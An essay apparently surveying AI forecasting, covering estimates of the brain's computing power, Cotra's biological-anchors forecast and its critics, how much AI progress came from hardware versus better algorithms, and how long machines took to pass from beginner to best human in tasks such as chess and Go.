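The estimate depends heavily on how often the model updates each synapse. If it has to update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, it needs at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it well. Running such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, partly because Beniaguev's team itself expected that a smaller network might do. He also points out that needing a big computer to predict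 something, such as a hurricane, does not show that the thing can do what the computer does.

Carlsmith gives Moravec's method less weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain, and nobody is sure how many operations it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest it takes more than Moravec estimated. Knowledge across the whole field is also limited. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has yet built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of conditions.

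Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, gave a higher estimate than Moravec. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in 2023. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post that updates Kurzweil's best-known chart, gets about the same number by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 200 spikes a second. But 200 spikes a second is about as fast as a typical neuron can fire. With Carlsmith's average firing rates, the same calculation gives 10^13 to 10^14, so changing the firing rate alone is enough to eliminate the difference between Kurzweil's estimate and Moravec's.

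Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) considered emulation, in which a computer reproduces the workings of a brain and not just its abilities. The computing required depends on how much biological detail matters. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, they suggest that if the weak electric fields around neurons affect thought, an emulation would plausibly have to divide the space between cells into small elements and track the field in each. An emulation can therefore need far more computing than a machine that only does the same tasks.

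Counting messages between neurons instead of operations avoids the question of what a neuron computes. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a supercomputer benchmark that measures how fast a machine can follow the links in a huge random network. AI Impacts treats the brain as such a network and multiplies 180 to 320 trillion synapses by an average firing rate. The result is 18 to 640 trillion TEPS, which implies 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. The method assumes that following one link is equivalent to sending one spike across a synapse, and it ignores whatever happens inside neurons.

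The best supercomputer of 2014 reached 23 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS), just inside the range estimated for the human brain. AI Impacts estimated that brain-level communication cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. It guessed that the price would fall tenfold every four years, and so expected it to reach $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2028.

| Source | Method | Operations per second | Spread |
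|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching operations | 10^12 | Single rough figure |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^13 | Single figure |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | Single figure |
| AI Impacts | Signals between neurons | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS | Factor of 36 |
| Carlsmith | Synapses × spikes × FLOP per spike | 10^13 to 10^17, best guess about 10^15 | Factor of 10,000 |
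| Kurzweil, via Yudkowsky | Neurons × synapses × top firing rate (as reconstructed) | 2 × 10^16 | Single figure |

Several of these methods share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. AI Impacts and Carlsmith both multiply the number of synapses by firing rates, and differ mainly in how much computation they assume each spike requires.

Exponential growth makes large errors in the target look harmless. In Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary dialogue, the character of Moravec remarks that even a mistake of three orders of magnitude is only ten years of Moore's law. That holds if computing per dollar doubles every year. At the rates of the last two decades the same mistake costs much more time:

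| Growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time | Years for a factor of 1,000 | Years to cross Carlsmith's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s, by Moravec's reading | 1 year | 10 | 13 |
| AI chips sold, 2023–25 | 1.7 years | 17 | 23 |
| Post-war decades, by Moravec's reading | 2 years | 20 | 27 |
| 470 GPUs, 2006–21 | 2.5 years | 25 | 33 |

### Did the hardware arrive on time?

Judging by listed prices and speeds, Moravec's forecast came true early. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists AMD's RX 7600, a consumer graphics card from 2023, at $270 and 21.5 trillion FLOP/s. Four of them cost $1,080 and reach 8.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a little short of 10^14. Adjusted for inflation, Moravec's $1,000 was nearly $1,900 in 2023, enough for six or seven cards and more than 10^14 FLOP/s, not counting the cost of a computer to run them.

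But Moravec counted instructions, many of which do no arithmetic, while the cards are rated in FLOP. The ratings also assume that every circuit is always busy, which rarely happens because data cannot arrive fast enough.

The comparison also depends on numerical precision. Nvidia's RTX 4090, at $1,600, does about 83 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second. According to a commenter on the post, its specialised matrix circuits do about 660 trillion at 8 bits, and about 1,320 trillion under a scheme that skips some of the multiplications by zero. That works out to 5 × 10^13, 4 × 10^14 or 8 × 10^14 operations a second per $1,000. The post's table mislabelled the 32-bit figure as 8-bit.

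An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, which is enough for the brightness of a pixel or for many of the weights in a neural network, but not for a long sum that needs an exact answer. The matrix circuits are also fast only at multiplying blocks of numbers in a fixed pattern. The number of low-precision FLOP equivalent to one instruction therefore depends on the task. Edge detection repeats one small calculation over every pixel, so a graphics card probably does it well. A program that branches often would run much less efficiently.

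Memory is further behind. Moravec thought a brain-like machine needed about a megabyte for each MIPS, or 100 million megabytes in all, and he got the same total by allowing a byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. Consumer graphics cards in 2023 held tens of gigabytes at most, thousands of times too little. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every step.

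Moravec's date looks about right for arithmetic but, so far, wrong for memory. Kurzweil's looks wrong even on the most generous 8-bit rating, by which $1,000 in 2023 bought about a 24th of his 2 × 10^16 operations a second. At 32 bits, it bought about a 250th. His chart shows growth that keeps accelerating. The post still expects this and puts the current doubling time at 0.93 years. Figures from a former chip designer, who replied in the comments, suggest that the doubling time has been getting longer, since a hundredfold improvement took six years up to 2003, nine years up to 2012 and eleven years up to 2023.

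### From running a brain to training one

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated when a machine would be fast enough to run humanlike software, assuming someone had written it. Modern AI software is produced by training, which takes far more computation than running the trained system. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

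Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on this difference in 2020. People usually call it "biological anchors". She used estimates of the brain's computing power to guess how large a neural network would have to be, then estimated how much computing it would take to train a network of that size. The forecast date is when someone could afford that training, given growth in spending, in computing per dollar and in the efficiency of algorithms.

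The computing needed for training is much harder to estimate than the brain's speed. Suppose training takes no more computing than a human upbringing. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do 10^24 FLOP in that time. This is about ten times the computing used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. With training budgets growing roughly fivefold a year, developers would have passed 10^24 FLOP by 2022, yet no model that year could do most human work. Either machines learn much less from each operation than people do, or the brain does more than 10^15 FLOP/s.

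At the other extreme, Cotra considered all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution leading to humans, which comes to more than 10^40 operations. Her more central anchors are based on training a brain-sized network on tasks of different lengths. A model that gets feedback after one second of work can learn much faster than one that gets it after a year. A year is about 30 million seconds, so the assumed task length alone can change the estimate by seven orders of magnitude. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors.

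According to *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), Cotra's forecast gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Transformative AI was Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040.

Many people who follow these debates now think Cotra's forecast was too late, and the main reason seems to be that it underestimated algorithmic progress, an input unrelated to biology. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) uses a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecast's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Crox also examined a 2023 version by Tom Davidson, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by adding the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. In both models, "effective compute" (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency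 of the algorithms) grew about 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. Algorithms were improving about threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown of six image-recognition models. They found that the computing needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, reasoning that researchers cannot directly optimise for a transformative model that does not exist yet. She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. The adjustment explains only part of her forecast's error. If she had kept the 16-month halving time, the effective compute in her forecast would still have grown less than fivefold a year.

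Alexander describes the gap between the models of 2020 and the average anchor as twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, closing that gap would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, which gives 2042, or about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth, which gives 2032. Crox's fuller recalculation of Davidson's model gives 2030.

### Do biological quantities constrain the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued about AI forecasts since the 1990s, thinks this whole approach is mistaken and that better inputs cannot fix it. He argues that the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, which can do the range of things people can) depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing can be graphed neatly. The brain is a single data point about how much computing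 evolution needed, using methods quite unlike an engineer's.

A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do things in parallel that a fast chip could do more efficiently one after another.

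The analogy seems to go too far. We can infer almost nothing about what a device can do from the fact that it uses 20 watts, while the number of operations per second does put some limit on it. Yudkowsky's characters try a version of this reply, arguing that supercomputers with 10^7 operations a second would surely be too slow and ones with 10^19 would surely be fast enough. He answers that hitting a range so wide would be no achievement. He has a point in terms of time, because getting from one end of the range to the other takes almost 70 years at the recent growth rate for AI chips.

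His imaginary Moravec also argues that evolution works without foresight, so engineers with as much computing as a brain should soon work out how to use it. Yudkowsky replies that by this logic, supercomputers should already have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. Moravec's own forecasting record supports Yudkowsky. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed early without coming close to human-level AI. Moravec wrote in 2004 that several already exceeded it, including one that Virginia Tech had built from 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million.

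Yudkowsky's more specific complaint against Cotra is that her estimate was bound to be too high. People keep learning about AI and rarely forget what they learn, so any estimate of the computing required that is based on today's methods will probably look too high later. Cotra's defenders can reply that her model accounts for this by assuming that algorithmic progress halves the requirement every two or three years.

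Yudkowsky argues that Cotra's approach treats every new idea as a way to do what older methods could already do, but with less computing. At Cotra's rate, methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If that were true, someone could have reproduced any 2021 result with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing. That is very hard to believe, since researchers in 2006 were only starting to find ways to train networks with more than a few layers.

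A defender of Cotra's forecast can still treat it as a soft upper limit. If no better method is found, brute-force training should work by about the forecast date, and a new method would only make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't rule out this reading, but the reading depends on confidence that brute force would work at all. It also means that Cotra's 50% date is no longer a date that AI is equally likely to arrive before or after.

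In his retrospective, Alexander finds no sign so far of the sort of paradigm shift that Yudkowsky seemed to expect, and thinks Cotra was right that progress would be smooth and measurable. But he thinks Yudkowsky was basically right to argue that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better.

Yudkowsky may deserve a little more credit than that. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and Cotra had taken her rate from an easy one. If algorithms don't improve at a single rate, his complaint about the discount was a good one, even without a new paradigm.

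Two other critics' objections have held up well. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, such as one about algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra's use of single values instead of ranges for such inputs made the model overconfident. The model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical.

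Alexander finds it encouraging that correcting two inputs moves an old model's forecast to 2030, "which matches the current vibes". But the match is with other forecasts, made by people who have seen the same data. The correction shows that the model's date was very sensitive to algorithmic progress. We still don't know whether the brain was a sensible target, and we won't at least until someone builds human-level AI.

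### A hardware date without the software

Carlsmith's method estimates how much computing is probably enough to match a human brain, given the right program. A more efficient program might need less, so human-level AI could arrive before hardware reaches that level. It could also arrive decades after, because the program may take that much longer to develop, as it did for Moravec's supercomputers.

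A hardware estimate is more useful for working out what such a program would cost to run. Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less, so he forecast when the $1,000 machine would arrive. Carlsmith's range includes 10^13, 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s. At the RX 7600's 2023 price, enough cards to reach those speeds cost about $130, $13,000 and $1.3 million respectively. At the bottom of the range, the cost of hardware would hardly affect whether an employer chose a machine over a person, while at the top it would rule out the machine for most jobs.

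This calculation changes if training a system takes vastly more computing than running it, because anyone with enough hardware to train the first one can also run a great many copies. Moravec similarly expected that a large computer at the factory would do the learning once, and every robot would leave with a copy of the result.

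## How much of AI's progress came from faster computers?

Moravec thought that the available computing power had determined the pace of AI progress for forty years. By his account, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the typical AI program still ran on a machine of about 1 MIPS. Later studies with better records also found that computing power mattered a great deal, but its effect is hard to separate from those of other improvements made at the same time. For recent language models, one central estimate is that about half of the progress came from more computing. Most of the extra computing came from bigger budgets, and better chips account for perhaps a tenth of the total gain.

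### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In the 1950s, AI laboratories had some of the largest computers in existence, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. After that, their budgets shrank about as fast as computers got cheaper. In the 1960s they paid a few million dollars for a mid-sized machine, and for most of the 1970s they used ageing PDP-10s. In the early 1980s they bought Vaxes for $100,000, and a few years later individual researchers got workstations that cost about $10,000. All of these ran at roughly 1 MIPS. By 1990 the cheapest personal computers ran at that speed and cost $1,000, so researchers had no reason to spend less. The power available to a single AI program then doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

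Moravec linked faster computers to a sudden run of successes in the 1990s. Programs recognised speech and steered vehicles across the country. In 1996 a theorem prover running for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer settled a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to resolve for sixty years. His most instructive example is programs that read printed text. At 10 MIPS, these programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The faster machines made a different method practical, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from the hardware or the method.

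Chess was the main exception to the freeze, because computer companies lent their best machines to chess programs for the publicity of winning. Between 1956 and 1997, the programs' ratings rose from about 800 to over 2700, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. Moravec also credits the improvement to a handful of good ideas and large stores of openings and endgames.

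In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the median researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by firing almost all the researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the most powerful computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show that its power had also stood still. Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines, which had thousands of processors, before 1990.

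Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a real supercomputer, and that the Connection Machines were a disappointment. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. He accepted that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have put them about seven years ahead, but expected the political backlash to cost the field 90% of its funding.

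When Hanson pressed him, Moravec built a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. If a thousand researchers have a workstation each, the hardware is powerful enough in year 20. If 125 researchers share the same computers, each has eight times as much power and the hardware is ready in year 17. With only ten researchers, it is ready in year 14. Moravec redistributed only the money for computers, and spending the saved salaries on hardware as well would bring the last date forward by another year. But many discoveries depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years.

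That answer is a large concession, because it makes progress depend on the number of researchers as well as on their computers. Hanson pointed out that the model still lacked an equation for how researchers and computers combine to produce progress. Without one, the best plan under the model might be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap.

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of fields. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because these seemed to need so much computing, and preferred problems where they thought the shortage was knowledge. Moravec said that human intuition needs enormous amounts of both computing and knowledge. Language models have strengthened his case since 1998, because they acquire much of their knowledge by processing huge quantities of text, which takes computing.

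### Five fields with better records

For each of the five fields they studied, Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line to data on performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
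| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

Some of these rows rest on much weaker evidence than others. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate the computing used. The oil result comes from one company, BP, because Thompson and colleagues dropped three others for thin or implausible data. They also removed the time trend from BP's record, because drilling gets harder as the easy wells run out, so the 85% refers only to the remaining variation.

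"Variation explained" is also easy to misread as the share of progress that computing caused, when it includes the effect of anything that improved in step with computing. The US weather agency's computing grew so steadily that the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of its variation. Satellites or equations that had improved at a similarly steady pace would probably fit the forecast errors about as well.

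Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields test the effect directly. A forecaster can let a calculation run for two hours instead of the usual limit of one and check whether the forecast improves. When planning its hardware, the Deep Blue team expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, close to the fitted 242. This is good evidence that more computing helps, but it doesn't show how much of the historical gain came from computing. Thompson and colleagues accept that their figures include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

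Chess shows how much better software can contribute without that contribution being visible in the fitted line. In that fit, factors other than computing account for only 12% of the variation. Yet a modern program could have matched Kasparov on a 100 MHz personal computer from 1994, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that Moravec attributed to Deep Blue. Tournament results rarely show this advantage, because early programmers did not have the later ideas and few people enter a new program on an old machine.

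Go programs gained a new method and more powerful hardware at almost the same time. In 2006, they improved greatly with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations. Two years later, the team behind the program MoGo combined the technique with a supercomputer. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo, when it beat Lee Sedol in 2016, used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as the chess computer Deep Blue had. Chips had become about 100 times better since Deep Blue, and AlphaGo used about 75 times as many processors.

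### Running old programs on new machines

A cleaner way to separate hardware from method is to test new methods on old hardware and old methods on new hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a "time leap challenge" in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this with solvers for a standard logic problem, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware, so twenty years of better methods had contributed about as much as twenty years of better machines.

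Koch and colleagues made a similar comparison for linear programming, the mathematics of choosing the best plan under constraints. Between about 2001 and 2020, hardware made the solvers 20 times faster. Better algorithms made them another 9 times faster, or 50 times for the harder version in which some quantities must be whole numbers. These ratios leave out most of the benefit, because no speed-up factor can be calculated for a problem the old program never finishes. In one recent test set, 62% of the problems had once taken more than 24 hours and now took 104 seconds on average.

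Grace's 2013 survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. The data were noisy, and she had to rely on whatever comparisons people in each field had happened to make.

Rates of improvement vary widely around averages like this. Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) covers more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems of a million items, 30 to 43% of the families improved faster than hardware did. Many others barely improved. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, but the share fell in later decades, possibly because some algorithms had already reached their theoretical best.

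Better algorithms often help more on larger problems. A simple method of sorting a list of n items takes about n² steps, and a good one takes about n × log₂ n. The good method is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million. Someone who sorted only short lists would see little algorithmic progress until they bought a computer that could handle long ones. This dependence on size also makes it hard to estimate how much of AI's progress came from better algorithms and how much from faster computers.

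### Who paid for the extra computing?

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has grown much faster than chips have improved. In 2018, OpenAI estimated from about five years of data that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold a year. According to Ho and colleagues, a larger study by Sevilla's team in 2022 found a doubling about every six months, or fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about fivefold a year for the models that use the most compute, as does Epoch AI's 2026 dashboard.

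Cheaper computing accounts for a minority of the growth in training compute. If performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, the recent rate for AI chips, then fivefold annual growth in training compute requires another factor of about 3.4. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for about a quarter of the growth, or about a sixth at the 30% a year that Rahman found for leading chips. The rest comes mostly from higher spending, though developers can also get more operations from the same chips by training for longer or keeping them busier.

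If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would increase by a factor of about 3,000 over the five years to 2030. Chips improving at 49% a year would provide a factor of seven, and the remaining factor of more than 400 would have to come from higher spending and longer training. Forecasts that extend the trend therefore depend mainly on what investors will do.

### How to put a number on a better method

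Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed result. Ho and colleagues estimated it from 231 language models that researchers had tested on standard collections of text between 2012 and 2023. The result they tracked is the "loss", which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They started from a known formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Ho and colleagues give N and D more weight each year, treating a later model as if it were larger and trained on more text than it was. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the yearly growth in these adjusted, or "effective", values of N and D combines into one growth rate for effective compute.

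In the preferred model of "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models", better algorithms halve the computing needed to reach a given loss, a measure of prediction error, every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which most people round to three. The paper estimates that from 2014 to 2023 these gains were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in computing, while computing itself grew roughly a million-fold. Growth in computing therefore supplied a little under 60% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. When the paper instead measures how much each factor reduced loss, computing accounts for 60 to 95% of the improvement.

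Nobody has observed the 22,000-fold saving. No pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold saving, and the early models were all small. Developers also tended to adopt better methods and larger machines at the same time, so the data provide little evidence for the formula's estimate of how much each contributed.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around part of this problem by comparing models that differ only in size. They first combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score C for each model, then assumed that

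C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit from more computing and b is the quality of the method. Meta trained each family of Llama models by the same recipe at several sizes, so the differences within a family show the effect of computing alone. Averaged over three families, k is 0.168. Knowing k makes it possible to calculate b for every other model, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading ones.

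To convert that rise into an equivalent increase in training compute, we divide 0.297 by 0.168, which gives 1.77. Raising compute by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, would have improved the score by the same amount, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell about sixfold a year.

The estimate is very sensitive to k, which is in an exponent. Two families imply a fall of four- or fivefold a year. The third, Llama 3.1, has a lower k and implies a fall of about twentyfold, and nobody has explained the difference. Including statistical error, the estimates range from a factor of 1 (no progress) to a factor of 50 a year.

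The same figures give a rough estimate of how much recent progress came from computing. Fivefold growth in training compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 points a year, and better methods add 0.30, so computing accounts for a little under half of the progress. Better chips account for about a tenth, because they provide only a sixth to a quarter of the growth in computing. Using the Llama 3.1 value of k would lower computing's share to about a third, and using the highest of the three values would raise it to 55%.

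### Why do the estimates run from 2 to 60?

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives by far the highest figure. It fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and finds that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This is "catch-up" progress, the rate at which it gets easier to repeat what someone has already done. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is reachable, and can train a small model on the answers of a larger one.

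The 60-fold figure also includes gains from post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model after it has learned to predict text. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate leaves these out. Some of the post-training gain is real progress, but reasoning models also use more computing when they answer, which a count of training operations does not include. Later models are also more likely to have been trained on questions like those in the benchmarks. So 60-fold is probably too high, even for catching up.

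In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. It halved about every 16 months, which is an improvement of only about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such estimates depend on the score chosen. An early model can reach an easy score with somewhat more computing, so the later method seems to save little. On a hard score, the early model might need an enormous amount, so the later method appears to account for nearly all of the progress.

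Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the savings by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern language model. Most individual changes saved less than half of the computing. Together, the changes, including the switch to a new type of network, reduced computing by a factor of 7.9, though multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for untested improvements still left the total below 100-fold, far short of 22,000.

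Most of the missing gain appeared in experiments that varied model size. Before 2017, the usual network for language was the LSTM, which reads text one step at a time. The transformer, which nearly all language models now use, can relate every word in a passage to every other. In these experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers was 352-fold.

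A better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training text multiplied the savings by another 3.7. This change also matters more at large scale. The remaining improvements multiplied the savings by about 2.6, for a total of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total.

That total is still below the earlier estimate of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at 6.5-fold, but it is wider because their total covers eleven years and the earlier estimate covers nine. They also extrapolated a long way. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope would greatly change the result at the amounts of computing used in 2023. They also may not have found the best settings for LSTMs, because few people have tried to train large ones.

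If these estimates are even roughly right, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. A developer might use the same transformer design every year but train it with more computing power each time. Measured against an LSTM given the same computing budget, the design would become 63% more efficient each year because its advantage grows with scale. The yearly gain would be zero if the baseline were an ordinary transformer, over which the design has a constant twofold advantage.

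| Estimate | What stays fixed | Fall in computing needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | One image-recognition score, 2012–19 | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction compared with an LSTM, 2012–23 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–23 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Score combined from 38 benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
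| MIRI | Capability of the most efficient models, 2023–25 | 16- to 60-fold |

Much of the progress called algorithmic may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, and found that most of the improvement came from the text. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer collections draw on the whole web, and their makers train a separate model to pick out the text that helps most. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may explain most of the gain, and warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

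### The price of a fixed level of performance

The price users pay to get a given score from a model falls when chips get cheaper, when models need fewer operations, and when competition cuts the seller's profit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, quotes a separate study by Gundlach's group, *The Price of Progress*, that tried to isolate the second cause. The group looked only at open models, to control for the effects of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year. Adding back hardware gains of 30 to 50% a year implies that the price itself fell roughly four- to four-and-a-half-fold a year.

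The threefold rate closely matches Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The match is weaker support than it looks because prices reflect the cost of running a model, while the 2024 estimate concerns the cost of training one. Developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, for instance by training a small model for longer. Falling prices also show only that last year's performance is getting cheaper, which could happen even if the best models did not improve.

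### What keeps the line straight

A smooth trend in AI capabilities depends on growth in at least three inputs: chips, budgets and methods. In the 2025 model, if spending stayed constant, computing would grow only through better chips, and its contribution would drop from 0.27 points a year to about 0.07. If methods kept improving at their previous rate, overall progress would slow by about a third.

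But methods might not keep improving at that rate. If most of their value appears only at larger scale, much of the measured algorithmic progress would stop when training runs stopped growing. Researchers would also find it harder to recognise important new methods, since a method that works best on a large machine can look mediocre on a small one. The AI laboratories of the 1970s, with their 1 MIPS computers, may have had the same problem.

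## How long have machines taken to go from beginner to best human?

Machines have taken from 3 to 49 years to cross the human performance range, the span from a beginner's level to the best human level on a task. Most of the cases with dates come from short studies that the research group AI Impacts published around 2020. Several of those cases start well above a beginner's level or stop short of the best human. On more recent benchmarks, AI systems have gone from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct in little more than a year, but part of that speed comes from how people design the tests.

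### Chess in points per year

Chess has the best records because players have ratings. Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points. This share is 50% for equal players, 76% for a lead of 200 and 91% for a lead of 400.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's Elo rating at about 800 and the highest human rating at 2882. A program reached 800 in 1957, and Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 in 2006. Chess programs therefore took 49 years to go from beginner to better than the best human, gaining an average of about 43 points a year. A program rated 43 points above another can expect to score 56% against it, so the average yearly improvement was small.

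The average player rates about 1500 and a professional about 2200, which splits the human range into three stretches of roughly 700 points: beginner to average, average to professional, and professional to best human. At 43 points a year, each stretch takes about 16 years, so going from average player to best human takes more than 30. Progress didn't slow after programs passed the best human. The best program of July 2020 was rated 3558, a gain of 47 points a year since Rybka.

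The starting point is uncertain because it comes from an unsourced graph in one of Moravec's books, and another unsourced graph puts a machine above 1000 in around 1950. Using the second graph would lower the estimated pace to about 34 points a year. The human maximum isn't quite fixed either, since top players now learn from programs, and AI Impacts thinks the record would be lower without that help.

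### Six other crossings

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner's rating | 2006, above any human rating | 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956, beats novices | 1994, takes the world title | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987, passes beginners | 2017, beats the top-ranked player | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998, beats new players | 2018, beats a strong professional | about 20 |
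| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, just below experts | 2016, level with experts | 20 |
| Limit hold 'em poker | 1997, above average | 2015, unbeatable | 18 |
| ImageNet | 2012, passes untrained people | 2015, passes a trained annotator | 3 |

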